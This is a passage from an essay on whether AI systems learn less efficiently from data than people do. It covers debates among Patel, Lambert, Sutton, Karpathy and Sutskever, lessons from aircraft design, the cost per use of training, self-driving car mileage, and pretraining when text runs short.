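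Driving is harder to explain by prior knowledge alone. Patel counts a teenager's 16 years of physical experience as well as 20 hours of driving practice, and still puts the total at least 1,000 to 10,000 times below what the carmaker Tesla and the robotaxi company Waymo have needed. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours. According to the essay that Byrnes answered, Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the teenager's total. Waymo's 200 million autonomous miles are about 70 times the teenager's total, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. These ratios are rough, because miles driven are not the same as data used in training, but they show that counting childhood experience greatly narrows the gap without closing it.

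Byrnes avoids the counting problem by asking whether anyone could repeat the teenager's course of learning with a machine. He suggests giving any known general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours of driving. He is confident that it would not drive as well as a person, because if this worked, companies would have done it instead of the far harder things they actually did.

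The essay's author replied that a car's computer is too small to run a model of the necessary size. He or she gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm, perhaps with a few extra techniques, could learn to drive from about two years of varied driving experience. That is more than 30 hours, and nobody has tried it. Byrnes's argument relies on nobody having succeeded, but it holds the data fixed, which few other comparisons do.

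### Rules for comparing different minds

Even when two learners start with similar knowledge, the test can favour one of them. Psychologists faced this problem long before modern AI, when they compared infants with adults and apes with children. Their main tool is to distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends using the same distinction to compare humans with machines.

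Infants may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. They stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected it to fall. A fairer test can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to it, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

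Firestone draws three rules from such cases: place human limits on machines, place machine limits on people, and adapt the task to whoever is performing it. Image classifiers show why the limits matter. They have to choose a label from a fixed list, which makes it less bizarre that they confidently label meaningless patterns as armadillos or crossword puzzles. In an experiment Buckner describes, people who also had to choose from such a list predicted the machine's labels with high accuracy.

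The training data can mislead in the same way. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* gives the example of a network that relies on texture because doing so worked well on its training images. This reliance would be a result of those images, and would not show that networks in general see differently from people.

Buckner thinks that critics also judge machines by an idealised human. He calls this "anthropofabulation", the habit of defining a mental ability by human standards while exaggerating how well people meet them. One charge he disputes is that machines need too much data. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, trained on over 160,000 recorded games and then played over 100 million against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that people undercount human experience. They count ten minutes with a new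 toy as one example, but at 10 to 12 images a second an infant gets at least 6,000 views of it. Since the brain also replays and recombines memories during sleep and daydreaming, he thinks a fair count would be in the tens of thousands.

That count mixes two quantities, fresh experience and the number of times a learner goes over it. Successive views of a toy are nearly identical, and replay adds no new information from outside. Byrnes adds that someone absorbed in a memory pays little attention to the senses, so replay partly replaces new input. If we count only fresh experience, as the definition of sample efficiency requires, replay does not cancel the human advantage. Replay may instead explain that advantage, and engineers can copy it.

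Buckner's objection is stronger against the claim that people can learn a new handwritten character from one example. They have already spent years reading and writing, which the experiment does not count. He concludes that we cannot fairly criticize neural networks for needing more data than people until we know how much experience prepares a person to learn so quickly. That standard is too strict, because even a rough upper limit on human experience, as in the driving example, can be informative.

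Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the same distinction to language models. They argue that researchers readily doubt a model's successes but take its failures at face value. A failure may instead come from a demand of the test that is separate from the ability being tested. For instance, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing whether a model can tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Asking the model which sentence was better often gave worse results than checking which one it assigned a higher probability to. Some models also fail when they have to answer at once but succeed when they can write out intermediate steps.

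Defenders could explain away any failure this way. Millière and Rathkopf therefore require that the side demand be separate from the ability in question and that it actually lower performance, and they recommend looking inside the model to check. Even then, people disagree. Some models that did well on letter analogies got worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics saw a lack of general reasoning, while defenders blamed the need to count positions in the new alphabet, which the models were bad at.

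They also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a solution is not genuine unless it works as the human one does. A general method for adding counts as competence at addition, however little it resembles the human method, whereas a table of memorised sums does not, because it fails on new sums. The same caution applies to borrowing from the brain, since a mechanism that is sufficient for people may not be necessary for machines. Earlier work had suggested that feedback connections were necessary for some visual reasoning tasks, but Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that they might not be.

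### A worked case: verbs in nested sentences

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the doors holds are rusty", "are" has to agree with "keys", despite the singular "man" and the verb "holds" in between. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people handled difficult sentences of this type better than language models did. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Andrew Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences.

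Lampinen put a few examples in the models' input to make up for this. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the human participants had faced. A few examples are unlikely to teach English agreement from scratch, so they probably clarified the task. They may also have taught some of the skill, but so may the training the people received.

In the corrected test, humans no longer appeared to outperform the models, though the models had still read far more English than any participant. Both needed only a little new material for this task. Someone could therefore cite the experiment for or against human sample efficiency, depending on whether they count everything a learner has read or only what it had to learn for the test.

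### Conditions for a fair comparison

Patel's claim about learning a new programming language could be tested directly, with experienced programmers and a pretrained model. A fair test would meet these conditions:

- **Starting knowledge.** The language is an invented one that neither side has seen. The researchers report what each side knew beforehand, including anything the designers built into the model.
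- **Teaching.** Both sides get the same manual, examples, exercises and feedback.
- **Counting.** New material and repetition go into separate totals. Rereading a page counts as repetition for the programmer, and so does a second training pass for the model.
- **Answering.** Each side can work in a way that suits it, with enough time or computation to reason, and the researchers judge the programs by running them on new problems.
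- **Scrutiny.** The researchers look for shortcuts behind the successes and for side demands behind the failures, on both sides.
- **Durability.** If the claim is about lasting skill, both sides take the test again later, without the manual.
- **Method.** A solution does not lose marks for being unlike a human one, unless the purpose is to compare mechanisms.

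## The argument that comparing AI with people is a distraction

Lambert made his objection in a comment on Patel's June 2026 essay. He compared the preoccupation with sample efficiency and continual learning (going on acquiring lasting skills during use) to a bad career strategy, in which people work on their weaknesses instead of making the most of their strengths. He accepted that the human brain proves such learning possible. But nothing guarantees that a machine with this ability would be the most interesting AI, he thought, and building one might take $100 trillion of research on chips and methods. Meanwhile, he was sure that existing technology would transform people's lives. His argument has four steps:

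1. AI research aims at useful capability, not a copy of human cognition.
2. A good guide to research picks out the improvements that pay most for the effort.
3. Comparing AI with people picks out weaknesses that are costly to repair, with no certainty of success.
4. The comparison therefore misdirects effort, unless the aim is to replicate human cognition.

Patel agreed that laboratories should keep scaling what works instead of scrapping it in the hope of a breakthrough. But he thought that studying how AI differs from people shows what researchers must solve before they reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. He also argued that if models are this useful without learning as people do, a model that did would be far more powerful, and more frightening. It would combine human learning efficiency with the advantages of software,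 such as speed, the ability to train on vastly more data and easy coordination between copies.

The first reply is mostly about what to expect from AI, while Lambert was mostly talking about what to work on. When another reader pointed this out, Lambert answered that he supports fundamental research and only denies that it determines progress at the frontier. The second reply challenges his argument more directly, because it gives a reason to expect a larger benefit from fixing the weakness. But it doesn't show how likely a fix is, and a large possible benefit is a poor basis for deciding how much to spend when the odds are unknown.

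### People as a yardstick

Few AI companies want to copy human cognition for its own sake, so the first premise is largely true. But a company can define usefulness by comparison with people. Dwarkesh Patel says the laboratories have two main objectives, to automate white-collar work and AI research. Lambert advises against taking these stated goals too seriously. He thinks the laboratories name them because nobody can picture what AI will do, and that their real plan is to advance the technology and make money later.

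Customers may take the comparison between AI and people literally. *Andrej Karpathy* (Willison, 2025) quotes Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, as saying that we should think of an AI agent almost as an employee or intern we would hire. An employer who wants to replace an accountant needs a system that can do the accountant's whole job, including learning a new client's odd filing system in the first month. The amount of text used to train the system doesn't matter to the employer, but the number of examples it needs on the job matters a great deal, because the client may have only a few to give.

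This makes human performance a relevant standard, but AI doesn't have to learn the way people do to meet it. The developer could meet the employer's standard with a new learning rule, a file of notes that the model rereads each morning, or enough advance training that few clients present anything unfamiliar. If the employer only wants a tool for the accountant to use, the comparison with people matters much less. One reader of the exchange similarly accepted Lambert's advice for technology that complements people, but thought that anyone who predicts the replacement of all work has to say exactly what is improving.

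### When a weakness is worth repairing

Lambert's career analogy works for people because colleagues can cover for their weaknesses. Suppose a job has ten steps that all have to go right, and a system succeeds 99% of the time on nine of them and 50% of the time on the tenth. If the steps are independent, it completes the job about 46% of the time. Perfecting the nine strong steps raises this only to 50%, whereas improving the weak step to 90% raises it to 82%. If a person takes over the weak step and never fails, the success rate is 91% without any new research. Lambert's strategy therefore suits a company that keeps a person in the job much better than one that wants to remove the person.

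The best use of effort also depends on what others are working on. Lambert observes that the leading laboratories are already pursuing the current approach as fast as they can. If so, one more researcher on that approach may add little, while a neglected problem could be worth the risk for a few people even if it would be too risky for the whole industry. Another reader made a related suggestion to Lambert, that better learning methods might be the only way for open projects to catch up with much richer companies.

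The $100 trillion figure in the third premise is a guess, and Lambert gave no calculation for it. Some ideas from biology have been cheap. Reinforcement learning grew partly out of psychologists' work on how animals learn from rewards, and convolutional networks drew partly on studies of the visual cortex in cats. People remember these successes, and nobody has counted the biological ideas that failed. Still, the two examples show that comparing machines with animals does not always lead to expensive problems.

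### What aircraft designers took from birds

A popular argument against copying the brain is that aeroplanes don't flap their wings. Early designers nevertheless studied birds closely. Leonardo da Vinci's notebooks contain sketches of birds and bats as well as flying machines. A bird's wing both holds the bird up and drives it forward. Around 1799 the English engineer George Cayley took the decisive step away from flapping by giving these two jobs to separate parts, with a fixed wing for lift and another device for thrust.

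Later designers still borrowed from birds. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who made about 2,000 glides in the 1890s, had measured the lift of curved, birdlike wings. Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that buzzards seemed to regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and he and his brother Orville controlled their aeroplane by twisting its wings. They also tested scores of small model wings in a wind tunnel to get measurements they could not get by watching buzzards. Designers eventually replaced the twisting with hinged flaps. They kept the curved wing and the idea of controlling roll, but did not copy birds' feathers or flapping.

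Orville Wright later compared learning the secret of flight from a bird to learning magic from a magician, since you notice the trick only once you know what to look for. Anyone who hopes to learn from the brain faces the same problem. Aircraft designers could measure lift and drag, so they could work out which features of a wing mattered. Neuroscientists don't yet know how the brain solves credit assignment, so it is hard to say which of its features matter for learning, as the curve of a wing does for flight, and which an AI system could do without, as aircraft do without feathers.

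Engineers still study birds. The BIRD Lab at the University of California, Davis, says that aircraft designers still can't reproduce many desirable characteristics of bird flight, and it tries to find out which of them are useful for machines. Its *Mission & Vision* distinguishes three ways of using biology. Biomimetic design copies a natural feature, and bio-inspired design often leaves the underlying principle vague. The lab prefers "bio-informed" design, in which engineers first identify the principle and then build on it.

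Flapping wings are sometimes useful in a machine. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Bird-inspired robot swims, plunges, and flies using flapping wings*, engineers at MIT and the Swiss university EPFL built a 250-gram robot that flies, dives, swims and takes off again from the water without a propeller. Water is about 1,000 times denser than air, and diving birds cope partly by folding their wings. The engineers instead used flexible wings that bend under the load, which reduced wingtip movement underwater by 60 to 90% as the wings flapped faster. They copied the flapping because one pair of wings had to work in both air and water, but found a simpler substitute for the folding. An airliner's wings only have to work in air. What to copy from nature therefore depends on the job, and the same applies to an AI system that has to learn from one client.

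### The bitter lesson

Lambert also wrote that an obsession with human intelligence is the "least bitter lesson pilled" approach to AI. The phrase comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that used ever cheaper computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge. Researchers call an idea "bitter lesson pilled" if it gets better as they add computing power.

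Sutton thought that human knowledge had helped at first and then held the field back in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In chess, his first example, most researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game. They were dismayed when a system based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and some complained that this was not how people played. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with the addition of learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In vision, networks with only a few built-in assumptions, such as convolution, replaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by hand.

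These examples partly support Lambert, since many of the losing researchers had modelled their programs on how they believed their own minds worked. But Sutton was objecting to building in the *contents* of minds, such as ideas about space and objects. He wanted researchers to build in only the methods an agent could use to learn such things, so that agents would "discover like we can, not [...] contain what we have discovered". His objection still leaves plenty of room to study how people learn.

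The lesson is also about computation, which can increase without more human text. A method that used ten times the computing power on each page and learned ten times as much from it would fit the essay very well, so Patel can claim Sutton's support too. But the essay also gives him reason for caution. A learning rule "copied from the brain" is really copied from someone's theory of the brain, which may turn out no better than the chess researchers' theories of their own thinking.

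Sutton's essay is an interpretation of history, and it doesn't establish that the pattern it describes will hold for every future problem. He chose his own examples from four fields, two of which are board games with perfectly known rules.

### Sutton's squirrel

In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Patel pointed out that people had used the essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton thought it was an open question whether the models were an example of the bitter lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also absorb a great deal of human knowledge, and the supply of internet text is limited. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

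Sutton uses "experience" to mean a continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards. The learner acts, sees what follows, and changes its behaviour to get more reward. A language model in pretraining instead learns what a person wrote in a given situation. Sutton thinks it can't tell whether that was the right thing to do, because it has no goal and doesn't adjust when something unexpected happens. He also denies that animals learn from examples of correct behaviour, pointing out that squirrels don't go to school. He thinks that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

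Patel countered with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting a seal in the Arctic involves so many steps, from preparing the bait to making the meat safe, that no one could work them all out alone, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton agreed, but considered imitation a small addition to trial-and-error learning and prediction, which people share with other animals. If Sutton is right, the comparison should focus on how every mammal keeps learning throughout its life, and Patel's estimate of how many words a teenager has heard is itself a distraction.

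Patel also asked why developers could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that they could, but that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly, and he speculated that researchers become too attached to it. The history of Go supports his view, since AlphaGo began by learning from human games and lost to its successor AlphaZero, which had seen none. Olmo 3 is evidence for Patel's approach, because reinforcement learning could improve that model only after earlier training had enabled it to succeed some of the time. Nobody has yet shown that a system can do as well on language tasks by learning from experience alone.

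The two have since moved closer together. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but did not lead civilisation to a dead end. He expected language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that follow Sutton's vision. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson and said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed did not object to pretraining, only to the models' inability to keep learning afterwards. Sutton described babies and animals as a source of inspiration but not a constraint.

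### Karpathy's animals and ghosts

Karpathy (2025) responded to the first interview in *Animals vs Ghosts*. He agreed that language models are not a pure case of the bitter lesson, because people write the pretraining text, select the fine-tuning examples and design the reinforcement learning tasks. But he doubted that anyone could find a single algorithm that learns everything from experience. People usually cite AlphaZero and animals as proof that such an algorithm is possible, but Karpathy thinks Go is too simple and closed for us to learn much from it about the real world, and that animals don't start from nothing.

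His example is a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't do this if it started by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning agent would. He concludes that evolution has already done much of the training and that DNA carries the result. AI developers can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain models on internet data instead, which he calls "our crappy evolution".

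The zebra is good evidence that a genome can store a complex skill. But human babies take about a year to walk, and no genome contains instructions for how to program in Python. The example therefore weakens Sutton's appeal to animals more than it weakens Patel's comparison with a student programmer. According to thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy also thinks animals use reinforcement learning only for tasks that don't involve intelligence.

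Karpathy describes today's models as ghosts, imperfect replicas distilled from humanity's documents. He says developers might gradually make them more like animals, or the ghosts might stay as different from animals as planes are from birds and still change the world. This resembles Lambert's view, but Karpathy draws a different practical conclusion. He thinks the leading laboratories may be too absorbed in refining their current methods, and that researchers could still adapt several powerful ideas from animals, including curiosity, fun, play among many agents, and culture. He says he holds these opinions with "double digit percent uncertainty".

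### When the human mind is the subject

The distraction argument does not apply to anyone who wants to replicate human cognition. Cognitive scientists come closest to having this goal, since they build models to explain how people think. Yet they too disagree about whether comparing people with current AI is helpful.

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that comparing AI with people often does harm. They give a mathematical proof that learning to behave like a person from examples of human behaviour is intractable, meaning that as situations become more complex, the computation required grows too fast for any realistic computer, even with ideal data. They conclude that existing systems are at best decoys, and that scientists who treat them as models of the mind will misunderstand it. They would rather use the mathematics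 of computation to test whether a theory of thinking is possible. One weakness of the proof is that it covers a very broad class of behaviour, and real human behaviour may have regularities that make it much easier to learn than the worst case.

Another objection, from Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues' *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), is that an image-recognition network can make good predictions while relying on different features from the ones people use. These networks had become popular models of human sight because they predicted people's judgments and brain activity better than rival models did. But if the cats in a set of photographs have both a typical shape and a typical texture, a network that uses only texture will give the same answers as a person who uses only shape. To find out which feature each is using, researchers have to vary one feature at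 a time, for instance by showing a cat with an elephant's skin. On many such tests, the networks did not behave like people.

Wanting to replicate the mind is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a comparison to be informative. A company that has never wanted to copy the brain can still learn from a well-controlled test of where its model falls short of a new employee.

### The brain as proof that it can be done

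A view between Patel's and Lambert's is that the brain is proof that efficient learning is possible but doesn't show how to build it. A physical system can become a competent adult after about 210 million words, given a childhood of other experience and whatever evolution supplied. This doesn't mean that ordinary computer chips can do the same at a reasonable price, or that researchers can find the right starting point without a search as long as evolution's. Human efficiency may also not be the limit, just as birds were proof that heavy things could fly but aeroplanes can now carry far more than any bird, including 300 passengers at a time.

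Flapping Airplanes, a start-up founded in late 2025 by Aidan Smith and the brothers Ben and Asher Spector, is betting on roughly this view. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, the company wants AI to learn more as people do and estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than AI, which is at the high end of the range. The founders are considering new loss functions and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent, and they are not committed to the brain's own methods.

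In *Better Wings*, GV, one of the company's investors, criticizes a "scale orthodoxy" in the big laboratories and predicts that the next leap will come from a different approach, not a bigger cluster of computers. GV stands to profit if others agree. The Decoder also describes Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, which has the more modest goal of using 100 times less data. Tworek says he left because this kind of fundamental research was no longer a priority at OpenAI. His account fits Lambert's description of the laboratories and suggests that they have left the problem open to newcomers.

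In October 2026 Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its value in January, although it had no product. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Asher Spector's current reasoning that "demand for AI is going to outpace chip and data supply". The company has also been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and Spector says that even a 10% gain in performance per chip would be enormously valuable. Lambert recommends this sort of improvement, which has nothing to do with how people learn. The valuation shows that investors think cheaper learning would be profitable, but the company has yet to show that it can achieve this. To do so, it would need to train a model on, say, a hundredth of the text used for an existing one and match its performance, at a price other developers would be willing to pay.

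## The argument that learning from internet-scale data is acceptable if it works

Developers who already have enough data don't need to wait for a more efficient way of learning. They pay to train a model once and can use it as often as they like, so even very wasteful learning can be cheap per use. Dwarkesh Patel emphasizes sample efficiency, but he accepts this argument for much of today's AI business. He notes that nobody would train a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer. The reading would take more than a lifetime, and the person could then work on only one project at a time. A company, however, can spread the cost of training a model over billions of sessions.

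### The cost per use

Suppose, to take invented figures, that training a model in some skill costs $10 million. Over 100 million uses, training adds $0.10 to the cost of each use. Over 500 uses, it adds $20,000. In general,

cost per use = T/n + c

where T is the cost of training, n is the number of uses and c is the cost of running the model once. If a person would charge h for the same work, training pays for itself once n exceeds T/(h − c). With a running cost of $1 and a human price of $50, that takes about 204,000 uses.

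The formula also shows when better sample efficiency would be worth paying for. A method that cut the cost of training by 99% would save less than ten cents per use in the first case and $19,800 per use in the second.

Wasteful learning is therefore acceptable only under four conditions. The data must exist, or someone must be able to make them, because otherwise no budget is large enough. The task must recur often enough to make n large. Someone must be able to check the results, to supply rewards during training and to catch mistakes afterwards. If one use in a thousand goes wrong unnoticed and costs $5,000 to put right, errors add $5 a use, fifty times the training cost in the first example. Finally, the world must change slowly, because an outdated skill stops earning back its cost. At a million uses a year, a skill that lasts ten years costs $1 a use, while one that needs complete retraining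 every month costs $120 a use.

### Four kinds of work

Common office work meets these conditions fairly well. Accountants, analysts and programmers at different firms do many of the same tasks, so developers can collect examples and train models on them in advance. Patel takes the AI companies' revenue as evidence that this training is enormously valuable. The approach works especially well in programming and mathematics, where a program can often check the answer. Even the smaller Olmo 3 model solves most of the contest problems in LiveCodeBench. A legal opinion is harder to check because its faults may not appear for years.

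Knowledge specific to one company fits the conditions badly. A firm may have only a few dozen examples of how it settles one kind of dispute, and may need the skill only a few hundred times before a reorganisation changes the rules. But a developer can pay once to train the general skill of reading unfamiliar documents and following them. If 10,000 companies each used that skill 500 times, a $10 million training bill would come to $2 per use. The model would then learn each company's rules from documents in its input. It couldn't learn what employees never write down this way, which would require some form of learning on the job.

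The main shortage in robotics is data. Households wash dishes every day and anyone can see whether a plate is clean, but the internet has far less data on hand movements than text. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, which suggests that the robots' bodies are not the main obstacle. Developers can create practice tasks in simulation. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever* that enough simulated training can make robots dexterous. He thought that teaching a real robot a new skill as quickly as a person learns one was still far out of reach. But if simulation is realistic enough, a robotics company may not need fast learning for tasks as common as washing dishes.

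Although each scientific discovery happens only once, much of the work behind it recurs, such as writing analysis code or searching for a proof, and a single discovery can be worth more than $10 million. Software can verify a formal proof quickly, whereas a claim about a new drug may need years of trials, so wasteful learning should achieve more in mathematics than in medicine. The AI laboratories hope it will also work well enough to automate AI research. According to Patel, they plan to do this first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency, which would make today's waste temporary.

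### What expert data cost

Where suitable data don't exist, developers pay experts to write worked examples, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. Other people build environments, which are simulated workplaces or sets of checkable tasks used to train models by reinforcement learning. Patel says the companies that sell this material earn billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions, but he gives no source.

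Expert data can still be cheap per use. If 300 experts each spent 200 hours on a skill at $100 an hour (again invented figures), the data would cost $6 million, or six cents per use if the skill were used 100 million times. A thousand such skills would cost $6 billion, which only the largest companies could afford, and many of those skills would have far fewer users.

Competitors may also get much of the benefit. Patel cites a finding by the research organisation Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He thinks they catch up because their developers can buy a leading model's answers and train on them, even though its training methods stay hidden. If so, the industry spends less on each skill, but each company has less reason to be the first to pay for it. The short delay could have other causes, such as published research and employees who change jobs.

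### Sutskever on generalisation

The number of skills that need their own training data depends on how well a model generalises, meaning how well it performs on cases that differ from those in training. If practice on tax returns also made a model better at audits, the developer could spread the cost of that training over both skills. Sutskever told Patel that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he considered this more fundamental than any particular fault in how developers train them.

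Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought that models resemble the first. The analogy illustrates the claim, but it doesn't show that long practice makes a skill narrow, because anyone who does very well after 100 hours probably has unusual talent. Patel also wondered whether pretraining already gives a model the equivalent of the 10,000 hours.

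Sutskever's other example came from using models to write software. A user points out a bug, and the model apologises and introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first. He found this hard to reconcile with the models' high scores on difficult tests. One of his explanations was that companies design their reinforcement learning tasks with the tests in mind, perhaps without meaning to, so scores rise faster than usefulness. He also suggested that reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded, in which case the failure would come partly from the training method. The anecdote is about the models of 2025, and we can't tell from it how often the failure happened.

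Sutskever's argument from recent skills is better. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals for seeing and moving, so inherited knowledge might explain why people learn to drive so quickly, but it had no time to prepare anyone for mathematics or programming. Since people also learn those reliably, Sutskever concludes that people may simply have a better learning algorithm than AI models do. The brain scans of programmers complicate this, because learning Python draws on areas that people already use for logic, so an old ability may have prepared them for the new skill. Sutskever also allows that neurons may do more computing than we think, which would make human learning harder to copy.

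The claim can't be true of every task, since models did at least as well as people in Lampinen's corrected test of verb agreement. But high scores in mathematics and programming don't refute it unless we know how closely the problems resemble the training data. A direct test would give people and a model the same practice on one set of tasks, then compare their improvement on related tasks that neither had practised.

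### Self-driving cars

A teenager needs only about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive by Patel's estimate, or 10 by Sutskever's. Self-driving car companies have needed years, even though driving should suit learning methods that need a lot of data. Cars can record huge amounts of it, millions of people make similar trips every day, and crashes are easy to detect.

The Spanish newspaper El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, with about 50 million more each quarter. The count on Tesla's dashboard, which covers miles driven under a human driver's supervision, passed 18 billion in November, with 40% of them in cities, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*. The table updates the comparison with a teenager, again assuming 30 miles an hour.

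| | Hours of driving | Times the teenager's practice | Times the teenager's waking life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo, driverless | 9 million | 450,000 | 97 |
| Tesla, supervised | 600 million | 30 million | 6,400 |

Neither total measures how much data the software needed to learn. Tesla's counter adds up the trip distances that cars report when they park, including trips with older versions of the software. Waymo drove most of its miles after its software was good enough to use, so those miles are a product of training. According to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Waymo took ten years to reach its first 10 million autonomous miles and one more year to reach 20 million. Twenty million miles of driving equals only about seven of the teenager's waking lives, but each billion miles of Waymo's simulated driving adds about 360.

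Driving more miles doesn't by itself make a car safe without a driver. Sina Auto's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里* (2026), a reposted news item, reports that Elon Musk had said Tesla needed about 10 billion miles of data for safe unsupervised driving. Tesla passed that total by May 2026, but its customers still have to watch the road. Waymo carries passengers without a driver, with about a sixty-sixth of Tesla's current mileage. Tesla also runs a separate robotaxi service, but its mileage is unclear. Amar Ujala reports that Tesla's counter for rides without a safety monitor passed 6 million miles on 24 November, and the company claimed 10 million autonomous miles on 2 December. To cover the difference in eight days, each of its roughly 1,300 vehicles would have needed to drive nearly 400 miles a day, so the two totals probably don't cover the same kinds of miles. Kothari notes that Tesla did not say whether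 the 10 million included supervised driving.

By Waymo's own figures, all this training has produced a driver that is very good on average. El Español reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes that cause death or serious injury. Waymo can also reuse one trained driver on a large scale. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports regulatory data showing about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026. If, for illustration, developing the driver cost $10 billion, spreading that over ten years of rides at this rate would add about $55 to each ride, which is still a lot for a taxi. At ten times the rate, it would add about $5.50. Nearly half the miles also carry no passenger, which raises the running cost.

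Driverless cars still have trouble in unusual situations. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state then banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market. Waymo said that the construction zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions. People drive into construction zones too, and a few incidents aren't enough to compare rates. But the incidents fit Sutskever's view that human drivers are more robust, and they show that a regulator may still ban a system with a good average record from a particular kind of road.

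Self-driving cars may need so much data partly because their computers are small. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion weights at half a byte each. The brain has roughly 3,000 times as many synapses. The car's memory limits the number of weights, so under the scaling law for language models, more driving data can reduce only the loss that comes from limited data. If the remaining loss exceeds the acceptable error, no amount of driving data is enough. The law describes text prediction, so we can't use it to calculate that limit for driving, but the same trade-off probably applies.

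Byrnes doesn't accept that size or expense explains why no known general algorithm can learn to drive the way the teenager does. The car's computer limits what a company can sell, but researchers could test a much larger learner in a data centre connected to a driving simulator. Companies have had little reason to try this, since they couldn't fit the result into a car, so the lack of a demonstration is weaker evidence against known methods than it appears. Still, anyone who thinks known methods are enough must predict that this experiment would work.

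### When the data run short

Car companies can collect more miles of driving data, but the supply of text is harder to increase. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while the computing developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. Developers will therefore want to use the extra computing to train models that learn more from the same text.

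Developers can start by repeating their data. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), earlier experiments found that about four passes through a dataset work almost as well as fresh text. Further passes help until about the sixteenth, and the benefit ends by the fortieth. After that the model mostly overfits, memorising its training text instead of learning patterns that hold elsewhere. Larger models overfit faster. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) gives a formula for when developers should stop repeating data and use the computing power for a larger model.

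Kim and colleagues gave their models only 200 million tokens, close to the number of words a person meets by age 18. With the usual training recipe, making more passes over the data or using larger models eventually made the results worse. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and so discourages memorisation. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. A single model with 1.4 billion weights then matched what the usual recipe would achieve with 2.09 times as much data.

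They got a larger gain from an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same text but with different random starting weights and in a different order. Averaging the predictions of five models raised the saving to 3.75 times. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models.

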